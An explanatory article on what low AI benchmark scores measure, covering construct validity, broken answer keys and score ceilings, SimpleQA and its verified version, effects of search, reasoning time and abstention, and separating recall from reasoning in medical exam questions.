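# Whether a low benchmark score measures more than factual recall

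## What a low benchmark score can mean

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same set to several AI models and compare the scores. Most benchmarks today test large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce text of their own and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and policymakers treat them as signs of what AI can do.

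A bad score can have lasting effects. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how, in 1987, the first speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the best AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped cause an "AI winter", a long period with little interest or funding.

A model can score low on a reasoning test because it reasons badly, because it lacks obscure facts needed to answer the questions, or because the marking software rejects its correct answers. People tend to assume the first cause, but the published percentage looks the same in all three cases.

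### From an ability to a number

Suppose a team wants to measure how well models reason about deadlines. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the team writes items, which are single questions or tasks. One of them reads:

> A parcel reaches a buyer in London on Wednesday 1 April 2026. The shop accepts returns for ten working days, not counting the day of delivery. Weekends and bank holidays are not working days. What is the last day the buyer can return the parcel?

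The answer key is Friday 17 April 2026. Finding that date requires knowing that Good Friday (3 April) and Easter Monday (6 April) are bank holidays in England, and then counting ten working days. Thursday 2 April is the first, Tuesday 7 April is the second and Friday 17 April is the tenth.

Knowing that 6 April is a bank holiday is recall, which means producing a fact or solution met in training without working it out. Counting the days is a simple case of judgement, used broadly here to mean choosing, weighing or deriving an answer that knowing the relevant facts does not settle by itself. But if a model's training data included this exact item and its solution, a problem known as contamination, the model could recall "17 April" without counting.

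The team then chooses a marking rule. The simplest is exact match, which gives one point if the model's answer matches the answer key character for character and zero otherwise. The team writes 200 items of this kind, adds up the points, divides by 200 and publishes the score, say 41%.

Each of these steps makes the score depend on something besides the ability. Answering the item requires knowledge of English holidays, and exact-match scoring depends on how the model writes dates. The average gives every item the same weight regardless of difficulty, whereas item response models estimate each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

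### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they test for traits such as personality that nobody can check directly. They say that a good test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

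Construct validity has several parts. Content validity is how fully the items cover the important parts of the ability, so a deadline test made up entirely of parcel returns would have little of it. Convergent validity is agreement between the score and scores on tests of the same or closely related abilities, such as another team's test of scheduling. Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement between the score and measures it should be unrelated to. If deadline scores rose and fell with knowledge of the world's public holidays, the test would look more like a test of factual recall.

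Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers consider any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. After reviewing those by hand, 29 experts kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used to measure that, how the scoring worked and what its authors claimed.

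Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions covered concepts whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so in most of the papers a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

The 53.4% figure is, if anything, too high, since it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. It is also less precise than the decimal implies. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. These limitations don't change the overall finding that nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

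If a benchmark requires facts that it is not meant to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing models on those facts directly and then adjusting the scores, so that a model does not lose points for reasoning because it lacked knowledge. The deadline team, for example, would ask separately which days in April 2026 are bank holidays in England. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format, and allowing retries. This matters because 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some of their marking, and 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON, a notation for data that programs can read.

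The advice is easy to follow for the parcel item, which depends on two facts that anyone can list. It is much harder to follow for an expert question in chemistry or law, because its writers may not be able to list everything they assumed.

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that no test can be validated in isolation. Before writing any items, researchers should state how the ability being tested relates to other abilities and to simple tasks, and therefore which scores should rise together and which should not. These predicted relations form a "nomological network", an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. In their view, the network also gives a word like "reasoning" its meaning.

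Freiesleben reaches this position by criticizing two alternatives. Under Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability really exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane doesn't require a real inner attribute, only that the conclusions people draw from a score be justified. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" is.

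Freiesleben uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities, as an example. The theory treats reasoning as a weighted mixture of narrow tasks, such as continuing number sequences and solving logical syllogisms. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores, and Freiesleben's example treats emotional intelligence as independent of them. If a model scores very high on "reasoning" and very low on working memory, the test is poor, or the theory is wrong for language models, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature.

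Freiesleben raises two obvious objections. The first is that the theory describes people, and abilities may be related differently in a language model. Freiesleben accepts this but defends the human theory as a starting point, arguing that readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. The second, from Borsboom, is that correlations are never enough to show what a test measures. Freiesleben answers that if a causal structure exists, it will produce correlations, so a test that fails to show them is suspect on any account.

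A practical difficulty seems at least as serious. Newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so even scores for unrelated abilities rise together across a group of models, which makes the discriminant check hard to pass or interpret. Correlations can cast doubt on the 41% as a measure of reasoning about deadlines, but because they describe a whole group of models, they can't show why one particular model got the parcel item wrong. To find out, someone has to change the item, or the conditions around it, and see what happens.

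### Rival causes of failure

At least six things can make a model lose the point on the parcel item. One involves the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop.

| Cause | How it could arise with the parcel item | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model does not know that 6 April is a bank holiday | The model cannot name the holiday when asked, and answers correctly once the prompt lists the holidays |
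| Faulty reasoning or judgement | The model knows the holidays but counts the day of delivery as day one | The model has every fact it needs in front of it and still gives a wrong date, on a short item with a sound key |
| Sheer length | The item lists 100 parcels and earns the point only if all 100 dates are right | The model handles single parcels well, and its success falls steadily as the list grows |
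| Answer format | The model writes "17/04/26" and exact match rejects it | A person rereads the rejected answers and finds correct ones |
| Scaffold | The software offers no calendar, or cuts the model off early | The same model does better with other tools, other instructions or more time |
| Broken item | The author of the key overlooked Easter Monday | Experts solve the item afresh and agree with one another but not with the key |

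A wrong answer by itself seldom shows why the model got it wrong. A model that answers 16 April may have missed one of the two holidays, or it may have known both and counted the day of delivery, which leads to the same date. And if whoever wrote the answer key overlooked Easter Monday, 16 April is marked correct, and a model that correctly answers 17 April loses the point.

Supplying the missing fact is a good but imperfect test, because a list of holidays in the prompt also hints that holidays matter. A careful team would therefore both ask the model about the holidays in a separate conversation and add them to the item. If the model cannot name the holidays but answers correctly once it has the list, it lacked the fact. If it can name them but still needs the list to get the date right, it had the fact and failed to use it, which is closer to a failure of judgement. If it gets the date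 wrong even with the list, the error is in the counting.

A model can score low on long items even if its success rate at each step is high and constant. If it gets each parcel right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* parcels right is *pⁿ*. At 98% per parcel, it would get a list of 35 entirely right only 49% of the time. If success falls faster than *pⁿ* as lists get longer, a constant error rate doesn't explain the result. The model may lose track of long lists, or the later steps may be harder.

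A low score can also have several causes at once. A benchmark of 200 items may contain some with wrong answer keys, some that depend on obscure facts and some that are simply difficult, and the published score combines the results on all of them.

### Broken items and the ceiling

The effect of broken items is the easiest to put into a formula. An item is broken if its wording, answer key or tests can cause a correct response to be marked wrong or a wrong one to be marked correct. Let *b* be the share of broken items in a benchmark of *N* items, *c* the model's pass rate on the sound items and *g* its pass rate on the broken ones.

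There are (1 − *b*)*N* sound items, and the model passes a share *c* of them. There are *bN* broken items, and it passes a share *g* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the score:

*S* = (1 − *b*)*c* + *bg*

Suppose 20 of the 200 deadline items are broken, so *b* = 0.10. A model passes 162 of the 180 sound items (*c* = 0.90) and, by luck, one of the 20 broken ones (*g* = 0.05). Then *S* = 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815. The published score is 81.5%, although the model gets 90% of the sound items right. It failed 37 items, 19 of which were broken.

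If no response to a broken item earns the point, whether correct or wrong, *g* is 0. A perfect model, with *c* = 1, then scores only 1 − *b*, which is 90% here. This is the benchmark's ceiling, and a model close to it can raise its score only slightly by improving.

If a fraction *b* of a benchmark's items are broken, a model can score above 1 − *b* only by passing some of them. With *b* = 0.10, a score of 95% requires passing at least half of the broken items. The model might pass them because loose tests accept wrong answers, or because it learned the faulty keys from contaminated training data.

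The formula also limits how much of a shortfall broken items can explain. If a model scores 10%, with *b* = 0.10 and *g* = 0, its pass rate on the sound items is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%. For a model that passes 90% of sound items to score 10%, nearly nine in ten items would have to be broken. Faulty keys can account for much of the gap between 80% and a perfect score, but a very low score generally needs some other explanation.

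Auditors often recheck only the items that models failed, because wrong keys are likely to turn up there, but this can lead them to overestimate *b*. In the example, they would find that 19 of the 37 failures, or 51%, were on broken items. But *b* is the share of broken items in the whole set, which is only 10%. Using 51% instead would give a ceiling of 49%, well below the model's actual score.

### Combining results: Humanity's First Exam

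Even when a benchmark's items are sound, its score depends on how its makers combine the marks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, is an example. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

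The design removes several rival causes of a low score. The questions need no specialist knowledge, and each is a single exchange. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models worked without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), so the scaffold played almost no part. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, so a wrong answer key is unlikely for those questions.

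Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on the most familiar measure, pass@1, which is the success rate on a single try. The same five scored 100% on family pass@4, which counts success within four tries. Family pass⁴ is stricter. It extends an earlier measure, pass*ᵏ*, which requires success on all *k* attempts, to families of related prompts. Faisal explains that a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

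The same models can look flawless, very good or somewhat unreliable, depending on the scoring rule. The gaps between rules are far larger for weaker models. The weakest model got everything right in only 18.6% of the families, yet all 12 models in a representative group, from the strongest to the weakest, reached at least 98.5% on family pass@4. The weakest model can usually count mugs, but not every time, and the 18.6% alone doesn't show this.

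The 85.8% also implies that the errors cluster. If a model answered each prompt correctly 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get 16 right in a row only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that, so they must make repeated errors in a small number of families and get most of the others right every time.

The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so that score should be compared with the models' 96% to 98% rather than their 85.8%.

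A rule this strict also increases the effect of broken items. One prompt with a wrong answer key lowers the pass@1 score by at most 1/544. Under family pass⁴, it makes the whole family fail, which counts for 1/136 of the score, or four times as much.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so 97% isn't the models' success rate on easy questions in general either. This is a mild form of selection against models, a method that *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had already used to build a far harder test.

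Most of the remaining failures were errors of visual perception, which made up 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the two largest kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors were common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far less on visual prompts than on text and symbols. If faulty reasoning caused most of the visual errors, extra reasoning should have fixed more of them. It can't fix an answer if the model has misread the image, even when the rest of its reasoning is correct.

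## SimpleQA: a test that is hard because its facts are obscure

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, in late 2024. Models normally answer them without searching the web. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first aired (KVOS-TV). Most SimpleQA questions require recalling only one fact, unlike the parcel item, which required two facts and some counting.

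Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, present SimpleQA as a test of whether models get facts right and "know what they know". They make no claim about reasoning. Google researchers later used a language model to label SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, and it classed only 3.7% as needing any reasoning, such as working out the gap between two dates. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, still lists the set under "reasoning" as well as "factuality" on its *SimpleQA Verified* page.

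### Writing and checking the questions

Human workers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. For example, a trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The trainer had to ask which city or which company instead. Trainers also had to link to a web page supporting each answer.

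A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

SimpleQA is hard because the trainers who wrote it kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered it incorrectly. This rule favours facts that few web pages mention, so a SimpleQA score doesn't measure the share of facts a model knows in general. Anthropic's Claude models weren't used in the selection and also scored low, so the questions aren't hard only for OpenAI's models.

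To estimate how many items were broken, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions chosen at random. The marking software marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reread these and found that 15 were correct, 13 were the trainer's own mistakes, and 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. By this estimate, about 3% of items are broken and the ceiling on scores is about 97%.

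### Marking and scores

A language model compares each response with the answer key and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. If a question asks for a footballer, a response that names both the right one and a wrong one counts as incorrect, even if it hedges. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the model's grade on two.

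| Model, 2024 | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 |

The F-score combines two measures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the formula simplifies to:

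*F* = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

One more guess adds 1 to *A* and, if it is right, 1 to *C*, so it raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is above *F*/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing even when it is only 25% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that guessing can raise the F-score and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

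Scores have risen a lot since SimpleQA launched. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, another online list of scores, listed Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%.

### What Google changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They found wrong answer keys, many near-duplicates and a skewed choice of subjects. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Nearly a third of the answers were dates, and too many questions were about science and technology.

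They first kept only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and thinned out the most common topics and types of answer. This left 1,218 questions. They then checked those against several sources and removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted.

That is four times the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated, but the two figures describe different sets of questions. At several earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had deliberately kept questions that three leading models all got wrong, and such questions are more likely to have wrong answers in the answer key.

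They also made the marking of numerical answers less strict. The original answer key listed 8,282 UN Volunteers serving in 2019, so a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

Removing the disputed questions and loosening the marking raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, from 54.0 to 58.4. To keep the benchmark hard, Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that the leading models all got right, and the score fell to 55.6. Faulty answer keys and strict marking had therefore lowered the model's score by about four points, a small part of its shortfall from 100.

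### The open-book test

Researchers can test whether missing facts explain the rest by having a model answer the same questions twice, first from memory and then with a search tool or the source page. If the model fails only because it lacks the facts, its score should rise steeply the second time.

A low score on SimpleQA mostly measures factual recall. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with web search scored 90% and 88%, compared with 38.2% and 8.6% for the two models without it. Search eliminated about 84% of the larger model's failures and 87% of the smaller one's. It also shrank the gap between them from 30 points to two, so nearly all of the larger model's advantage on SimpleQA came from the facts it could recall.

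The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of search, because OpenAI had given the search versions extra training in using it. But Haas and colleagues also found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and they advise using the benchmark only to test what models can recall without tools.

Search helps less on Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert questions can also depend on obscure facts. There, search added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026).

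### When the open-book test misleads

A small rise is harder to interpret than a large one, because searching takes judgement too. A model has to choose its queries, weigh the sources and recognize the answer when it appears. *LiveBrowseComp* tests these skills on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. In one experiment, the models searched a fixed library from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without any tools (counting success within four tries) but 6.2% when searching this library. The models often abandoned correct answers, whereas a careful searcher who found nothing useful would have kept its original answer.

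They also struggled when the evidence was available. Across four models, 24.7% to 32.2% of the supporting evidence retrieved appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. So if search barely changes a model's score, the model may still lack the facts because it failed to find or use them. SimpleQA mostly avoids this problem, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its questions and a simple search will often find the right page. Giving the model the source page avoids more of the problem, but the question then becomes a reading exercise.

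A large rise in score can also mislead if the model finds the benchmark's answer while searching. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of this problem. Search results may reveal the benchmark's name, a page may contain context that narrows the search, or a page may state the answer.

A page that states the answer to a SimpleQA item is usually just a source for the fact, but for an item that needs working out, such a page also lets the model skip the working. With the parcel item, a list of bank holidays supplies the missing facts and leaves the counting to the model, whereas a page that reads "Friday 17 April" removes the need for either. Models that found the page with the date would score higher even if they already knew the holidays and could not count. An open-book test of a reasoning benchmark therefore has to block pages that contain solutions.

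Even a clean rise doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the answer and had it continue the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact in four ways without that text.

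The strongest models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them. The surrounding text may have made some answers easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Search would supply a fact whether the model had failed to store it or failed to recall it, so the open-book test cannot distinguish between these two failures. It can still separate both from faulty reasoning.

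### Extra reasoning time

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that this helps even on questions that need no working out. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified right with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The score was still 26.2%. The filler contains no information, so the gain must come from the extra computation the model does while processing it.

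Real reasoning also helps by bringing up related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. When Gekhman and colleagues allowed up to 100 tries per question, these recalled facts accounted for most of the benefit. They found no sign that reasoning helped more on complex questions than on simple ones, though few questions were labelled complex.

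Reasoning for longer adds little to accuracy. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models. OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning allowance rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but doubling it to 2,048 brought no further improvement.

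As these results show, reasoning also helps models remember facts. So if a model does better on a benchmark when it reasons first, that alone doesn't show that the benchmark tests reasoning.

### Declining to answer

Longer reasoning did change how often models answered. With more reasoning, the share of SimpleQA questions that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found that 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer with less reasoning. More reasoning reduced errors in xAI's Grok-3 mini, but in 93% of those cases the model declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

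A low score can therefore reflect caution as well as ignorance. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 got only 19.2% of all questions right, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5, but it attempted just 35.5% of them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. To try to remove this effect, Epoch AI began telling models in August 2026 that the exercise is "a guessing game, not a test" and asking for their best guess. Models then declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores.

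How often a model declines is thus partly a habit that a few words can change. Choosing the right questions to decline is a separate ability, because the model must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* shows the difference between two small OpenAI models. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong.

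The second model attempted 48% of the questions. Suppose that if it had attempted them all, it would have got 24% right, like o4-mini. If it had chosen at random which 48% to attempt, it would have got about 12% of all the questions right (0.48 × 24%). It actually got 22% right, so on that assumption it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

Newer benchmarks make this ability part of the score. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers, so declining to answer scores better than guessing wrongly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the benchmark's lowest rate of false answers among models that got at least 45% of the questions right.

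## Medical exam questions: sorting recall from reasoning

Almost all SimpleQA questions test recall. Medical exams also include questions that need only a single textbook fact, but other questions describe a patient whose symptoms could have several causes, and one score covers both types. Because developers often cite these scores as evidence of medical reasoning, researchers have tried to sort the questions by whether they require recall or reasoning, and to find out whether models saw them in training.

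### What the question sets contain

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams and practice tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most later work uses the US part, which has 12,723 multiple-choice questions averaging roughly 117 words. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) introduced a set of 193,155 questions, averaging about 13 words, from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training.

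Two other sets often appear beside them. PubMedQA pairs the abstract of a medical study with a research question, and the model answers yes, no or maybe. MedBullets consists of patient cases written for students preparing for the US exam.

The two items below are invented, but they resemble questions in these sets. Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots.

| | Heparin item | Chest-pain item |
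|---|---|---|
| Question | Which drug reverses the effects of heparin? | A 63-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has had severe, tearing pain in his chest and back for an hour. His blood pressure is 168/94 in the right arm and 122/70 in the left. An electrocardiogram shows changes typical of a heart attack. What should his doctors do next? |
| Options | A. Vitamin K; B. Protamine sulfate; C. Naloxone; D. Flumazenil | A. Give a clot-dissolving drug; B. Give heparin; C. Scan the aorta; D. Repeat the electrocardiogram in six hours |
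| Answer key | B | C |

Anyone who knows what protamine sulfate does can answer the heparin item. The findings in the chest-pain item conflict. The electrocardiogram suggests a heart attack, which doctors often treat with anti-clotting drugs, but the tearing pain and unequal blood pressures suggest a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Such a tear can also cause the electrocardiogram changes, and a clot-dissolving drug could kill a patient who has one, so the scan has to come first.

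### Labelling the questions

Researchers have separated recall from reasoning in several ways. Jin and colleagues used the form of the question. In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and two asked for a single piece of knowledge. In the sample from mainland China, only 25 described a patient. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) uses the exam stage, counting Step 1 of the US licensing exam as knowledge and Steps 2 and 3 as reasoning. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, uses a language model prompted to act as an experienced doctor and label each question "Understanding" or "Reasoning".

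Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to separate questions that test reasoning from those that test knowledge. Their examples came from a set of difficult, expert-reviewed questions published in *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025). Experts had labelled 1,861 of its text questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge. Thapa and colleagues held back 200 of these for checking and used the rest to train PubMedBERT, a small language model that had already learned from biomedical papers.

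On a final test of 100 questions, half recall and half reasoning, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently matched the original labels 79% of the time and agreed with the classifier on 81%. On 100 questions from other benchmarks, the classifier and an expert agreed on 85%. Random guessing would give about 50% on the balanced test, so the labels capture a distinction that experts recognize, but experts still disagree about roughly one question in five.

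The labels partly reflect question length. A simple model given only each question's word count predicted 72% of the labels correctly. Patient cases tend to be long, but a recall question with a paragraph of irrelevant patient history would also be long.

Thapa and colleagues then applied the classifier to 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks and found that 32.8% relied mainly on reasoning. The share was 97.7% for MedBullets, 65.4% for MedQA, 8.5% for MedMCQA and 4.2% for PubMedQA. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many questions each benchmark contributed. MedMCQA supplied a third of them, and if all 11 benchmarks counted equally, the share would be about 41%.

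The sorting also depends on how reasoning is defined. Jin and colleagues classed nearly all US MedQA questions as patient cases that need several steps of reasoning, while the classifier labeled about a third of them as knowledge. PubMedQA fits neither label well, because the abstract supplies the facts and the model has to interpret them.

### Scores on each part

Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning questions. The table shows five of them, all from 2024 or 2025.

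| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 56.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 36.0% |

The two groups of questions come from different sources, so these gaps may not show that models reason less well than they remember. MedXpertQA, which is hard throughout, supplied 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions. GPT-4o got 27.7% of MedXpertQA's knowledge questions right, compared with about 77% of the knowledge questions from the other ten sets.

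By a rough estimate from the published figures, GPT-4o would have scored about 57% on the knowledge questions if MedXpertQA had supplied 40% of them, as it did for the reasoning questions. That is slightly below its 58.5% on reasoning. The same correction lowers DeepSeek-R1's knowledge score from 75% to about 62%, also below its reasoning score. The overall gap between knowledge and reasoning scores could therefore come entirely from the choice of benchmarks. The other ten sets also differ in difficulty, so a gap may remain within some of them.

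A training experiment gives the labels only weak support. Thapa and colleagues further trained a version of Llama on 7,627 hard questions with worked solutions. Its reasoning score rose from 47.1% to 49.1% when these were reasoning questions and stayed at 47.1% when they were knowledge questions. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the type of question made almost no difference (49.0% and 48.7%). If the labels marked two separate skills, practice on reasoning questions should have helped reasoning more under both methods.

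### Whether the text shows how a model will answer

A label based on a question's text can describe what the question would require of a typical reader, but not whether a particular model will recall the answer or reason its way to it. Tearing chest pain with unequal blood pressures is a textbook sign of a torn aorta, so a model that has seen the combination many times may pick the scan by recall. Conversely, a model that had never learned the antidote to heparin might work out that it is protamine, since heparin carries a strong negative charge and protamine a positive one. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which sorts whole benchmarks this way, treats its labels as descriptions of the main demand because many benchmarks require both recall and reasoning.

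Experts can instead read the reasoning a model writes out. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) had experts do this for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and concluded that it could often read, reason and recall expert knowledge. But written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the answer. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 158 short, non-medical puzzles. Supplying the correct answer with each puzzle raised average accuracy from 28% to 85%, but the models mentioned the supplied answer in only about 20% of cases.

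Another approach is to design the test to separate recall from reasoning. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has 319 questions on what medical guidelines recommend, and 852 clinical scenarios that supply the information needed to answer. A model that fails a scenario is therefore less likely to have failed because it didn't know a fact.

### Taking away the answer options

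Multiple choice adds another way to score well, because a model can recognize the right answer or rule out the wrong ones. Scores usually fall when the options are removed. In *GlobalDentBench* (2026), a dentistry benchmark, models averaged 81.3% on multiple-choice questions, 64.5% on short written answers and 22.3% on questions based on real cases. But the questions also differed, so the format is only one possible reason for the decline.

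In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed this problem by giving models the same questions with and without answer options. Their main comparison covers 12 models and 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. With options, the best models reached 94.7% on MedQA, above human experts' 87%. Across the three sets, the average for all 12 models fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without, and every model lost at least 23 points.

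Lucky guesses would account for only about 6 of the 31 points. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a model that scores 82.3% knows 76.4% of the answers and gets the other 5.9 points by guessing.

Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute much of the fall to models using the options, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognizing the right one. Some of the fall probably comes from the questions. One MedMCQA question reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which has many correct answers without the options. A model can also give a reasonable answer that differs from the answer key.

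The marking seems sound. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each written answer with the key. An independent expert, a veterinarian, checked 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and rated the other borderline.

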